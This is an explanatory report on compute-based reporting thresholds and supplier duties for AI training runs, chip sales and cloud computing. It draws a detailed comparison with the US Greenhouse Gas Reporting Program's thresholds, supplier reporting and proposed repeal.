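# Reporting Thresholds and Supplier Duties for AI Training Runs, Chip Sales and Cloud Computing

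## What is a reporting threshold, and who can be made to report?

A reporting threshold is a level of activity above which a firm must tell a public authority about that activity. Governments use such thresholds where a few large actors account for most of the activity. Reports from those actors give a usable picture, and the rest do not have to file. The US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program works this way for emissions. Since 2023 the United States and the European Union have also written thresholds for AI, based on compute, the computing power used to train a model.

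### Reports, licences, limits and customer checks

A firm with a duty to report must send the information, sometimes before the activity begins, but it can act without waiting for an answer. A firm that needs a licence cannot lawfully act until it has permission. The *2026 Annual Report* (2026) of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, describes the effect of one such requirement. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments. If Nvidia had only had to report these sales, it could have continued them and spent some staff time on the reports.

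Licensing also produces information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, requires anyone applying to export advanced AI chips to attach a purchase order and state the total computing performance of the goods. BIS therefore learns much of what it would learn from a report, but only about transactions that need a licence. An American chip designer that sells to an American data centre needs no export licence, so it does not file an application.

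The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations marks the point at which extra duties begin, and a developer may lawfully train a larger model if it meets them. People often mistake the thresholds in AI law for limits, which cap the activity itself. A firm can break a limit even if it has reported everything honestly. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend using a threshold to pick out models that deserve a closer look, which should then settle which safeguards each model needs.

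A know-your-customer duty requires a seller to establish who the customer is, who owns it and sometimes what it will do with the product. Banks and airlines have long had to check identities in this way. The seller keeps this information, and the authority sees it only on request unless another rule requires the seller to report it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction for firms that rent out computing power, treating record keeping, verification and enforcement as separate roles and reporting as related but distinct. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, called for both kinds of duty. US cloud firms were to identify their foreign customers and to tell the government when one of them trained a highly capable model.

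### What to measure, where to start, whom to ask

Anyone drafting a reporting rule has to settle what firms will measure, at what level the duty starts, and who reports.

A reporting threshold has to use something a firm can count early enough for the report to be useful. Since nobody can count the risk a model poses, a threshold can instead use training compute, the total number of operations used to train the model. A developer can count this and can estimate it before the run starts. Heim and Koessler add that an outsider such as a cloud operator can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. They concede that compute tracks risk only roughly. Tests of what a model can do track risk more closely, but they are harder to carry out and their results come later.

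Lowering a reporting threshold catches more of the firms whose activity matters, but it also draws in more firms whose activity hardly does. Compute is a convenient measure because its cost rises roughly in proportion to its quantity. A threshold set in computing operations therefore also separates firms by budget, and a university laboratory will usually fall well below it.

The obvious firm to ask is the one that carries out the activity, but an authority can also ask an upstream supplier, a firm that makes, imports or sells a product whose later use the authority wants to know about. The greenhouse gas programme collects reports from both. Facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year generally report their own emissions, while fuel suppliers report what their products would release once burned, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's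 *What is the GHGRP?* (last updated August 2025).

Suppliers are attractive to regulators because there are few of them and they already hold the records. Millions of drivers burn petrol, for example, but far fewer firms refine or import it, and all of those firms keep sales records for their own purposes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a similar case for AI hardware. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Because chips are physical, sellers can count and withhold them more easily than data or algorithms, and a few companies dominate several steps of their production.

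The authority gives up information about how the product is used. This loss is small for fuel, because a litre of petrol releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, so the supplier can still calculate the emissions. The loss is greater for chips, since a chip's owner may train a model on it, run a finished model for paying customers, simulate the weather, or leave it unused.

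### The supply chain of AI compute

How much an upstream firm could report depends on its place in the supply chain. "Upstream" is relative. A cloud operator is upstream of the developer who rents its machines and downstream of the company that designed the chips in them.

The chain begins with a chip designer, usually Nvidia, which supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators (processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI), according to analyst estimates collected by Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, in a study of how concentrated each step is. Nvidia knows the exact performance of every chip, how many it has sold and whom it invoiced, but many of those it invoices are not the final users. Its direct customers include distributors and server makers as well as cloud companies and AI developers, and when a server maker buys the chips, Nvidia knows less about who eventually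 owns them. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026 estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan belonged to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia may well know more than a financial filing requires it to disclose, but here it gives only an estimate even of the continent where its products ended up.

Some designers do not sell their chips. Nvidia names Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft among the competitors with teams that design AI hardware for internal use. A reporting rule that counted only sales would miss that hardware.

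The design goes to a foundry, a contract factory that prints chips onto silicon wafers. Nvidia uses Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. A foundry knows how many wafers it has made, who they are for, and the size of each die, the individual piece of silicon, but not necessarily how fast the finished chip will run. US export rules therefore rely on a presumption, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry exporting an advanced logic chip must treat it as a data-centre chip that needs a licence, unless an approved or authorised designer attests to a lower performance or the finished package has fewer than a set number of transistors, in the basic case 30 billion. The foundry may estimate the transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by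 the transistor density of its manufacturing process.

The user is even harder to identify. TSMC stated in its 2024 annual report that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips and for what. Its legal exposure gives it a reason to say this, but a 2024 incident supports the claim. In October of that year, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities that one customer's chip might have reached a restricted entity. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips From China* (2025) names the recipient, through intermediaries, as Huawei, the Chinese company under US sanctions.

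Next, a packager joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that accelerators need. Three companies make essentially all of that memory. TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging, according to Akimitsu's figures, so the foundry and the packager are often the same firm. A packager can count finished accelerators, while a foundry can count only dies, some of which are defective.

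Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the final products, and server makers build the accelerators into machines. A server maker knows how many chips each machine contains and where it shipped the machine. Some machines go straight to a data centre, while others pass through a distributor, which knows its own buyer but may know nothing about the next one. Each resale adds another set of records that an authority would have to link to the others to trace a chip.

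The data centre or cloud operator is the first firm in the chain that can observe the chips in use. Heim and colleagues write that it has, at a minimum, billing information and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. They think it likely that operators could develop ways to tell from this whether a customer is training a large model and how much compute the job used, but they admit that the methods still need to withstand customers who try to disguise their work. Without access to the customer's code and data, an operator cannot establish what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

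The model developer knows all of that, as well as what it plans to train next, and only it can add up the work it has spread over several operators. Heim and colleagues doubt that developers' own reports will always be enough, since developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. A cloud operator could provide a check, but some developers run their own data centres or have close ties to the company that does. In those cases, both reports may come from parties with the same interests.

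Firms closer to the developer therefore know more about how chips are used, but the market is most concentrated further back in the supply chain. Akimitsu measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market, which reaches 10,000 when one firm holds the whole market. Advanced packaging scores 8,100. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, about the same as a market of seven equal firms, and its three largest firms hold 63 per cent. A reporting duty on one packager could therefore cover nearly all new accelerators but reveal almost nothing about training. Applying the duty to the three largest cloud firms instead would bring it much closer to the training, but would leave out more than a third of the market. These are market trackers' estimates, and the cloud figure counts revenue from all cloud services, so the same firms'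 share of AI compute could be quite different.

### Capacity and use

The word "compute" can mean either hardware's capacity, which is how fast it can work, or its use, which is how many operations it has performed. Capacity is measured in FLOP per second and use in total FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers (the form in which computers store fractions and very large values).

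The faster version of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's datasheet lists twice that, 1,979 trillion, with an asterisk. The higher figure applies to sparse matrices, tables of numbers in which the chip can skip half the entries because they are zero. The lower figure applies to ordinary, dense matrices.

US export rules use a third measure, total processing performance or TPP, because chips differ in the length of the numbers they handle and an 8-bit operation is less work than a 16-bit one. The rule's formula is

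TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is simply the dense datasheet speed. For the H100 that gives 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which a data-centre chip falls under the strictest controls whatever its size. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast and the TPP comes out the same. A thousand such chips have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. The version of the H100 that fits ordinary server slots is slower, with a TPP of about 12,100, so even an accurate count of "H100s" leaves some doubt about capacity.

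Getting from capacity to use takes two more facts, how long the chips ran and how hard:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on a given workload. Heim and Koessler leave it out of a simplified example in which an A100, the H100's predecessor, runs for a week at 312 trillion operations per second and performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. An H100 running at its peak speed for a week would perform 6.0 × 10^20. Real training runs achieve less, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some fail. At an illustrative utilisation of 40 per cent, the H100 would perform 2.4 × 10^20 operations in a week.

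The gap between peak and actual speed affects how quickly a firm reaches a threshold. At peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days. At 40 per cent utilisation they would take 29 days, and at 20 per cent nearly two months. An authority that knows only that a firm owns 10,000 H100s can calculate the most computation the firm could have done with them in a year, but the actual amount could be anything from zero to that maximum, and none of it need have been training.

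Chip sales records show how much computing capacity buyers have acquired, developers can report how much they use, and cloud operators can report some of both. The value of all reporting rules for AI depends on whether these reports can show who is using how much compute for training.

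## How does the US greenhouse gas rule divide duties between emitters and suppliers?

The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (GHGRP) requires both large emitters and suppliers of fuels and industrial gases to report under one rule. Firms have collected data since January 2010, so there is a long record of how the two duties work together. In September 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs the programme, proposed to end most of it.

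### From a spending law to a rule

Congress began the programme with a spending law, the Consolidated Appropriations Act for 2008, enacted in December 2007. The act gave EPA money to write a rule requiring firms to report greenhouse gas emissions "above appropriate thresholds in all sectors of the economy". EPA had nine months to produce a draft and eighteen to finish. A statement accompanying the act told EPA to cover both suppliers ("upstream production") and emitters ("downstream sources") as far as its Administrator thought appropriate. It also let the Administrator choose the thresholds and how often firms would report, so EPA decided almost everything about how the split would work.

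EPA's final rule, *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gases* (2009), came out in October of that year after about 16,800 written comments. In the preamble, where a US agency explains its choices, EPA based the rule on the Clean Air Act, mainly section 114, rather than on the spending law, which had only required it to spend at least $3.5 million on such a rule. Section 114 allows the Administrator to demand information from anyone who emits, anyone subject to the act, and anyone who may have information the agency needs to carry the act out. The last category lets EPA require reports from suppliers such as gas distributors, which release very little of the carbon in the gas they sell but know how much they sold.

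Firms had to start collecting data on 1 January 2010, about two months after the rule's publication, and file their first reports by 31 March 2011. Many objected that they could not buy and install the meters in time. EPA kept the date because it wanted the data for climate policies then under debate. For the first three months, however, it let firms use whatever measurements they already had, as long as they put these rougher numbers into the rule's standard equations so that the results would be comparable. A firm that could show it was unable to get its equipment by April could ask for more time, but not beyond the end of 2010.

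### Why the threshold is 25,000 tons

The general threshold is 25,000 tCO2e a year. One tCO2e is the amount of greenhouse gas that has the same warming effect as a metric ton of carbon dioxide. The law firm Foley & Lardner equates the threshold to the annual emissions of about 4,600 cars or the energy use of about 2,300 homes.

EPA compared four thresholds and estimated that the one it chose would cover about 10,000 facilities, according to Jones Day's *U.S. EPA Announces Final Rules for Mandatory Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, and about 85 per cent of US emissions. According to the preamble, a 1,000-ton threshold would cover ten times as many reporters as the chosen one, and a 10,000-ton threshold about twice as many. The other figures in the table are derived from these.

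| Threshold (tCO2e a year) | Reporters | Share of US emissions covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 100,000 | less than 95 per cent |
| 10,000 | about 20,000 | about 86 per cent |
| 25,000 (chosen) | about 10,000 | about 85 per cent |
| 100,000 | fewer than 10,000 | less than 85 per cent, with gaps in some large industries |

Lowering the threshold to 10,000 tons would have added about 10,000 reporters and covered one more percentage point of emissions. The supplier duty is probably part of the reason the gain is so small. If a refinery or gas company already reports the fuel that a small factory burns, a report from the factory adds detail but little coverage.

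Some commenters wanted the lower figure anyway. They expected future limits on emissions to start at 25,000 tons, and they wanted to see whether emissions would then shift to plants just below that level. Others asked for 100,000 tons to reduce the reporting work for industry. EPA replied that this would leave out so many plants in some industries that nobody could assess a policy for the industry as a whole. It also declined to analyse 50,000 tons in detail, because most facilities emitted either far more or far less than 25,000 and raising the threshold to 50,000 would have excused few of them. It helps to set a threshold where few facilities are close to it, because small measurement errors or changes in output then seldom decide whether a firm has to report.

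Another reason the agency used one threshold nearly everywhere is that many sites carry on several covered activities at once. The owner can add up the emissions from all of them and compare the total with one figure. A single threshold also keeps industries from complaining that their competitors face an easier test.

### Which facilities report

The rule defines a facility as everything on one site, or on adjoining sites, under common ownership or control. The threshold applies to each facility, not to the company. A company with ten glassworks that each emit 20,000 tons would report nothing, although it emits 200,000 tons in all. Some commenters asked for company totals instead. EPA answered that it needed figures for individual plants to design standards for them, and that a plant stays in place when its owner changes.

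In some industries every plant must report, however much it emits. The 2009 list includes aluminium, ammonia, cement, lime, nitric acid and petrochemical plants, oil refineries, and power stations that already reported their carbon dioxide under an earlier programme against acid rain. EPA explained that most of these reporting criteria were consistent with the 25,000-ton threshold, even where they did not mention it. The owner of a cement plant therefore doesn't need to calculate whether it reaches the threshold. Plants that make glass, steel, paper, lead or zinc, among others, must report only if they emit at least 25,000 tons.

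Any other site that burns fuel in fixed equipment, such as a hospital or a university with large boilers, has to report if it emits 25,000 tons from that equipment and the equipment has a combined rating of at least 30 million British thermal units (Btu) an hour. The rating works as a quick check. Coal releases roughly 95 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu, so boilers of exactly that size, burning coal at full power all year, would release

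30 × 8,760 hours × 95 kg ≈ 25,000 tons.

A site with smaller boilers can hardly reach the threshold, and its owner can establish this from the equipment's specifications without measuring fuel. A boiler's capacity limits how much fuel it can burn, just as a stock of AI chips limits how much computing its owner can do. The rule uses this limit only to exempt sites that could not reach the threshold, and the rest must report their actual emissions.

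Entering the programme is easier than leaving it. A facility must report once it emits 25,000 tons in a year. To stop, it has to report less than 25,000 tons for five years running or less than 15,000 for three, and then tell EPA why its emissions fell. A plant that emitted 26,000 tons in 2010 and 24,000 in every later year would have had to report through 2015. If it then went back above 25,000 in any year, it would have to resume reporting. These exit rules apply even to industries where every plant has to report at first, so a very small cement works can eventually stop. A firm can also stop if it closes all the operations that the rule covers. EPA added these provisions after the public comments. Without them, lower emissions would not have allowed a firm to stop reporting once it had crossed the threshold.

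The rule exempts research and development. It also requires nothing of car drivers or lorry fleet operators because, as Foley & Lardner explain, reports from fuel suppliers and engine makers cover vehicle emissions.

### What suppliers report

A supplier reports the greenhouse gases that would enter the air if customers burned, oxidised or released everything it had supplied that year. It does not have to find out what they did. It multiplies the quantity of each product by the gas that a unit of the product would release:

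potential emissions = quantity supplied × emissions per unit

and then adds up the results, after converting gases other than carbon dioxide into tCO2e. "Supplied" covers goods that a firm produced, imported or exported. Refineries and other producers generally report plant by plant, while importers and exporters report as companies.

The 2009 rule sets different entry conditions for different products.

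| Product | Firms that report at any size | Firms that report from 25,000 tCO2e a year |
|---|---|---|
| Petroleum products | Refineries that distil crude oil | Importers and exporters |
| Natural gas and the liquids separated from it | Local gas distribution companies; plants that separate the liquids | None |
| Liquid fuels made from coal | Producers | Importers and exporters |
| Industrial greenhouse gases, such as refrigerants | Producers | Importers and exporters |
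| Carbon dioxide sold as a product | Producers | Importers and exporters |

Producers have no minimum in any row, presumably because their plants are few, large and easy to find, whereas anyone who buys from abroad can be an importer. The supplier duty has since grown to cover greenhouse gases inside finished products. EPA's *Revisions and Confidentiality Determinations for Data Elements* (2024) lists importers and exporters of goods such as refrigerant-filled air conditioners and some insulating foams among the affected firms.

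The rule does not cover coal suppliers. EPA proposed to include them in 2009 but deferred them, along with ten other categories, to study the comments further. The 2024 table still lists suppliers of liquid fuels made from coal but not suppliers of coal itself. EPA therefore gets its data on coal mainly from the power stations and factories that burn it. Coal burned by small users goes unreported, but this gap is smaller than it would be for petrol because most American coal goes to large power stations, which report their own emissions.

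### 25,000 tons in gallons and cubic feet

A supplier keeps its books in gallons or cubic feet, so it has to convert the threshold into those units to know whether it applies. For gasoline (petrol) the conversion follows from the fuel's carbon content. A US gallon contains about 2.42 kilograms of carbon. When a carbon atom of mass 12 burns, it becomes a carbon dioxide molecule of mass 44, so the gallon releases 2.42 × 44/12, or about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The threshold is then

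25,000,000 kg ÷ 8.9 kg per gallon ≈ 2.8 million gallons.

An importer has to report if it brings in 2.8 million gallons a year, but not if it brings in half that. Divided by Foley & Lardner's figure of 4,600 cars, 2.8 million gallons is about 610 gallons per car per year, which is plausible for American drivers.

Natural gas is mostly methane. A cubic foot of pure methane at standard temperature and pressure releases about 0.053 kilograms of carbon dioxide when it burns. Pipeline gas also contains some heavier hydrocarbons, which have more carbon in the same volume, and this raises the figure to about 0.0544 kilograms. So

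25,000,000 kg ÷ 0.0544 kg per cubic foot ≈ 460 million cubic feet.

The answer would have been about 475 million with pure methane. The 3 per cent difference is typical of the errors in such a conversion, and it is small because chemistry fixes the ratio.

However, the supplier's figure covers only potential emissions. EPA counts industrial gases as if customers released all of them, although the refrigerant in a new air conditioner may stay there for years. It also counts a petroleum product that becomes plastic as if somebody had burned it. In these cases the reported amount of carbon is right, but the release may happen in a later year or never.

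### Coverage, and carbon that appears twice

Direct emitters report about 3 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, about half of all US emissions, according to EPA. Supplier reports raise coverage to between 85 and 90 per cent. The supplier duty therefore covers another 35 to 40 per cent of national emissions, largely from fuel that people burn in vehicles, homes and small businesses. More than 8,000 facilities and suppliers now report.

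Most of the remainder comes from sources that neither duty fits. The programme excludes agriculture and the carbon that forests absorb. EPA explained in 2009 that nobody could accurately measure the emissions of a single piece of land at a reasonable cost, because landowners would have had to supply many details about how they managed it. The US Greenhouse Gas Inventory, a separate publication, estimates these emissions nationwide.

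The two sets of reports overlap, so adding them together counts some emissions twice. Suppose a local distributor delivers 4.6 billion cubic feet of natural gas in a year and reports 250,000 tons. A glassworks burns a fifth of this gas and reports the resulting 50,000 tons as a direct emitter. The reports add up to 300,000 tons, but only 250,000 tons have gone into the air. To correct the total, EPA would have to know how much gas the glassworks bought from this distributor. Exporters also report the fuel they send abroad, which must be subtracted from the total produced and imported to find how much stayed in the United States.

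Some firms report as both emitters and suppliers. A refinery, for example, reports the greenhouse gases released at its own site and, separately, those its products will release elsewhere.

Several commenters in 2009 called the double reporting confusing and wasteful. EPA agreed that it was inherent in the design but kept it because the two sets of figures serve different policies. A standard for the carbon content of fuel applies to the supplier, and a limit on a factory's emissions applies to the factory, so an agency needs data from both to compare these policies. The reports did not have to add up to a national total, because the Inventory already supplied one. EPA had also considered designs that required less reporting. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009) includes an alternative titled "Only Upstream and Downstream Process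 Reporting". The title implies that suppliers would have accounted for the fuel, and factories only for the gases from their industrial processes.

EPA's answer is convincing as long as the Inventory provides an independent national estimate. Without one, an authority would have to remove the overlaps itself, which would require knowing who bought what from whom.

### What stays confidential

Emissions data that EPA collects under section 114 of the Clean Air Act must generally be public, even if a rival could use them to estimate how much a plant produces. Other details in a report may qualify for protection as confidential business information. In 2009 EPA put off deciding which details qualify and promised a separate round of public comment on each category of data. It has since made such decisions as it added questions to the reports. Anyone can look up a facility's published figures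 in FLIGHT, an online tool.

Secrecy matters more to suppliers than to emitters, because the tonnage a supplier reports is close to a sales figure. A competitor who knows the emissions per gallon can divide the tonnage by it to work out how many gallons the supplier sold. Publishing only an industry total helps if there are many suppliers, but if there are only two, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. This is a drawback of placing a reporting duty where the market is most concentrated.

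One way to avoid the problem is not to collect the sensitive number. In the supporting statement for its 2024 revisions, EPA describes a tool in its reporting software where firms enter certain inputs to be checked but not collected.

### 41 categories or 47?

Published counts of the programme's source categories (kinds of activity) differ. EPA still gave the number as 41 in August 2025. Holland & Hart's *EPA Proposes Sweeping Rollback Of Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025), a law firm article, gives 47 and reports that EPA's proposal would remove 46 of them.

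Most of the difference arises because the counts were made at different times. EPA's 2024 revisions added five categories from January 2025, bringing the total from 41 to 46: heating petroleum coke to purify it, ceramics, calcium carbide, a group of three industrial chemicals, and sites that store carbon dioxide underground while using it to extract oil. The remaining category may be manure management, which was in the 2009 rule but is not in the 2024 table of affected firms. EPA may count the categories in the legal text in one place and those it actually operates in another, which would explain the difference of one. This is a guess, and EPA describes the 2024 table as a guide, not a complete list.

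### The proposal to end most of the programme

On 12 September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting for the 46 categories, with 2024 as the last year. Only petroleum and natural gas firms would still have to report, and not again until 2034. In the fact sheet for its *Proposed Rule* (2025), EPA justified the change by saying it had found no statute that requires it to collect these data outside that industry. Congress has imposed a charge on some of that industry's emissions, and the reports are needed to calculate it. A law of July 2025 postponed the charge to emissions reported for 2034 and later (Lucus, 2025, *EPA proposes to remove GHG reporting requirements for most facilities*).

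EPA is right that the 2007 spending law does not clearly oblige it to run the programme indefinitely, and in 2009 it chose not to cite that law as its authority. But section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets EPA collect information it needs to carry out the act, and the dispute is about how closely that information must relate to a regulation. In 2009 EPA thought it enough that the data would inform a wide range of possible decisions under the act. In its press release, EPA (2025) objected that the programme, unlike others under the act, "is not directly related to a potential regulation" and has no material benefit for health or the environment. Jenks and Dewey (2025), in the Harvard analysis *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, call the legal argument aggressive and warn that if the courts accepted it, EPA would have less power to collect greenhouse gas data in future.

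EPA's records weaken the claim that regulators do not need the data. In the 2024 supporting statement, the agency wrote that it had used the oil and gas reports to improve its 2016 standards for that industry, and data on more than 1,200 landfills to develop that year's landfill standards. The claim fits EPA's present plans better. In February 2026 the agency repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. States and health and environmental groups are challenging the repeal in court. If EPA stops regulating greenhouse gases, it will have less need for the reports, and a legal basis for them that depends on carrying out the act will weaken.

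The other reason was cost. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *EPA Proposes to Repeal Most Greenhouse Gas Reporting Requirements* (2025) quotes the proposal's description of the programme as a significant cost to the firms it regulates. EPA expects the repeal to save firms up to $2.4 billion over ten years, or about $30,000 a year for each of some 8,000 reporters, though the burden varies widely between a site with a few boilers and a refinery. Answering further questions costs much less once a firm has meters and a reporting routine. The 2024 revisions added the five new categories and 122 new or substantially changed items for existing ones, and EPA estimated that they would cost about 2,700 respondents $5.4 million a year in total, or about $2,000 each.

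### Who wants to keep it

Many of the programme's defenders are outside EPA and use its data. The Treasury Department relies on the reports in its rules for two tax credits, for storing carbon dioxide and for making clean hydrogen. A project that claims the storage credit must follow an EPA-approved monitoring plan under the programme, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that otherwise favours lighter regulation. Holland & Hart report that EPA, in the proposal, called such purposes "not an adequate statutory basis" for continuing the programme and accepted that the Treasury might have to rewrite its rules.

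Companies use the data to sell abroad. Buyers of liquefied natural gas in Europe and Japan increasingly want evidence of an exporter's emissions, and a public government record is more credible than the exporter's own word. Large data centres with their own power plants often exceed 25,000 tons, and the foundation argues that official figures could also help their owners answer local opposition.

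It suggests making the programme voluntary, so that firms with a use for the data could keep reporting. (It also wrongly states that the programme began in 2007 as a voluntary one; Congress asked for mandatory reporting.) A voluntary programme would suit exporters and firms that claim tax credits, but it would not give a picture of national emissions, because the firms with the worst figures would have the least reason to take part.

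Companies that support an official register may still want to influence what goes into it. *Inside the struggle to dismantle America's greenhouse gas data* (2026), an investigation by the news site DeSmog, draws on records released under the Freedom of Information Act. It describes oil and gas companies that publicly urged EPA to keep the programme while privately pressing it to loosen the newer methods for counting methane. One consultant had predicted that under those methods some companies would report four to ten times as much as before.

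State governments also depend on the federal rule. At least nine state programmes borrow from it, according to National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*. New Jersey's requirements for gas utilities cite the federal measurement methods without specifying a version, so they could become unusable if the federal text were repealed. California's requirements cite the text as it stood on particular dates, so they would still work.

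### A rule in force without reports

As of late October 2026, EPA had neither completed nor withdrawn its proposed repeal, according to the National Law Review. The agency received more than 50,000 comments on the proposal. Senators Kevin Cramer, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, asked EPA to withdraw it. In October 2026, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin reportedly indicated that the agency had not yet decided the scope of a final rule.

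In the meantime, EPA has twice postponed the deadline for the 2025 reports, which would normally have been due by 31 March 2026. It first gave firms until 30 October and then, on 14 October, until 10 March 2027. It said that it needed more time to read the comments and that its reporting software would not be ready. It made the second change without first inviting public comment, under an exception for cases where an agency has good cause. On 22 October two environmental groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Environmental Integrity Project, challenged the extension in the federal appeals court in Washington. The 2026 reports are still due on 31 March 2027, three weeks after the 2025 reports.

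An agency rule gives a reporting duty some protection. To abolish the duty, EPA has to publish a proposal, consider the comments and defend its reasons in court, and more than a year after the proposal the rule was still in force. The AI reporting duties that rested on Executive Order 14110 had no such protection, because President Trump could revoke the order on his own authority. But an agency can leave a rule in place and still receive no reports if it keeps postponing the deadline or does not open the filing system. Colorado, whose own programme used the federal software, had to design workbooks and a form to keep to its October deadline.

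Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* points out that a later administration could bring the programme back under the same or a similar rule. How easily it could do so depends on the reasons EPA gives for the repeal. If EPA says only that the reports cost too much, a later administration can weigh the costs differently. If EPA says that section 114 does not allow it to collect the reports, and the courts agree, a later administration may need a new law. Even a law gives limited protection. The oil and gas industry's reports are the only ones EPA has not proposed to abolish, because Congress attached a charge to them, but Congress later postponed the charge until 2034.

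## When does a training run have to be reported?

A developer that intends to offer a general-purpose model in the European Union must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will take more than 10^25 operations. The United States has no federal equivalent. The Biden administration began to set one up with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump ended the effort. California and New York also use the 10^26 threshold, but neither state requires developers to report training runs.

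| Rule | Training threshold (operations) | Must the developer report the run? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the BIS proposal | 10^26 | Yes, including runs planned for the next six months | Order revoked in January 2025; proposal never final |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes, within two weeks | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | No | In force since January 2026 |
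| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### The American attempt

Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report. The first was for companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training activities, how they protected them from intruders, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behaviour. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to file the second kind of report.

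Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller size.

BIS began by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning these models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent reporting duty in the Federal Register (2024). On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a developer would have had to email BIS if it was conducting a run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months of that date.

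Because the notices came every three months and looked six months ahead, BIS would have heard twice about a run planned well in advance. But it could have learned of a quickly planned run only after training had started. If a company decided on 1 May to start a run on 1 June, its first notice would have been due on 15 July, six weeks into the training.

The email only had to identify the activity. BIS would then have sent questions on the topics in the executive order. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report before it could stop reporting. The greenhouse gas programme similarly requires several years of lower emissions before reporters can stop.

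BIS thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, compared with more than 8,000 that report under the greenhouse gas programme. It expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The duty would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It could also have covered universities and research centres, though few could have afforded a run of that size.

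BIS's proposal was somewhat unclear about which runs counted. The preamble described a duty for dual-use foundation models, but the proposed regulation applied to "any AI model training run" above the threshold. Under that wording, the developer of a very large weather model would also have had to report its training run.

### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require these reports, which Congress had not asked for. The act allows the president to prepare American industry to supply the national defence. It also includes a power to demand reports and records for several purposes, including studies of what the industrial base can do. BIS had long used this power to survey industries about their production, supply chains and finances.

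BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models, whether those models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable them. This is a fair reason to ask who has the hardware and what they plan to train, but a weaker reason to ask for test results on, say, whether a model helps amateurs make pathogens. BIS connected those results to defence by saying the government had to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who might use such models. Under reasoning this broad, the government could use the act to ask about almost any powerful technology.

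The act also forbids the government to publish information from these surveys unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. People outside the government therefore could not have examined a developer's report to BIS the way researchers and neighbours can examine a factory's emissions, which the Environmental Protection Agency must generally publish.

### How large is a reportable cluster?

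BIS also wanted quarterly notices about clusters, which are groups of machines joined by fast links so that they can work on one task. Link speed matters because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave them idle. The executive order had covered machines in a single data centre with links above 100 gigabits (billion bits) per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. BIS kept the computing figure, raised the link speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the single-data-centre requirement, so two neighbouring sites with a fast enough connection could have counted as one cluster.

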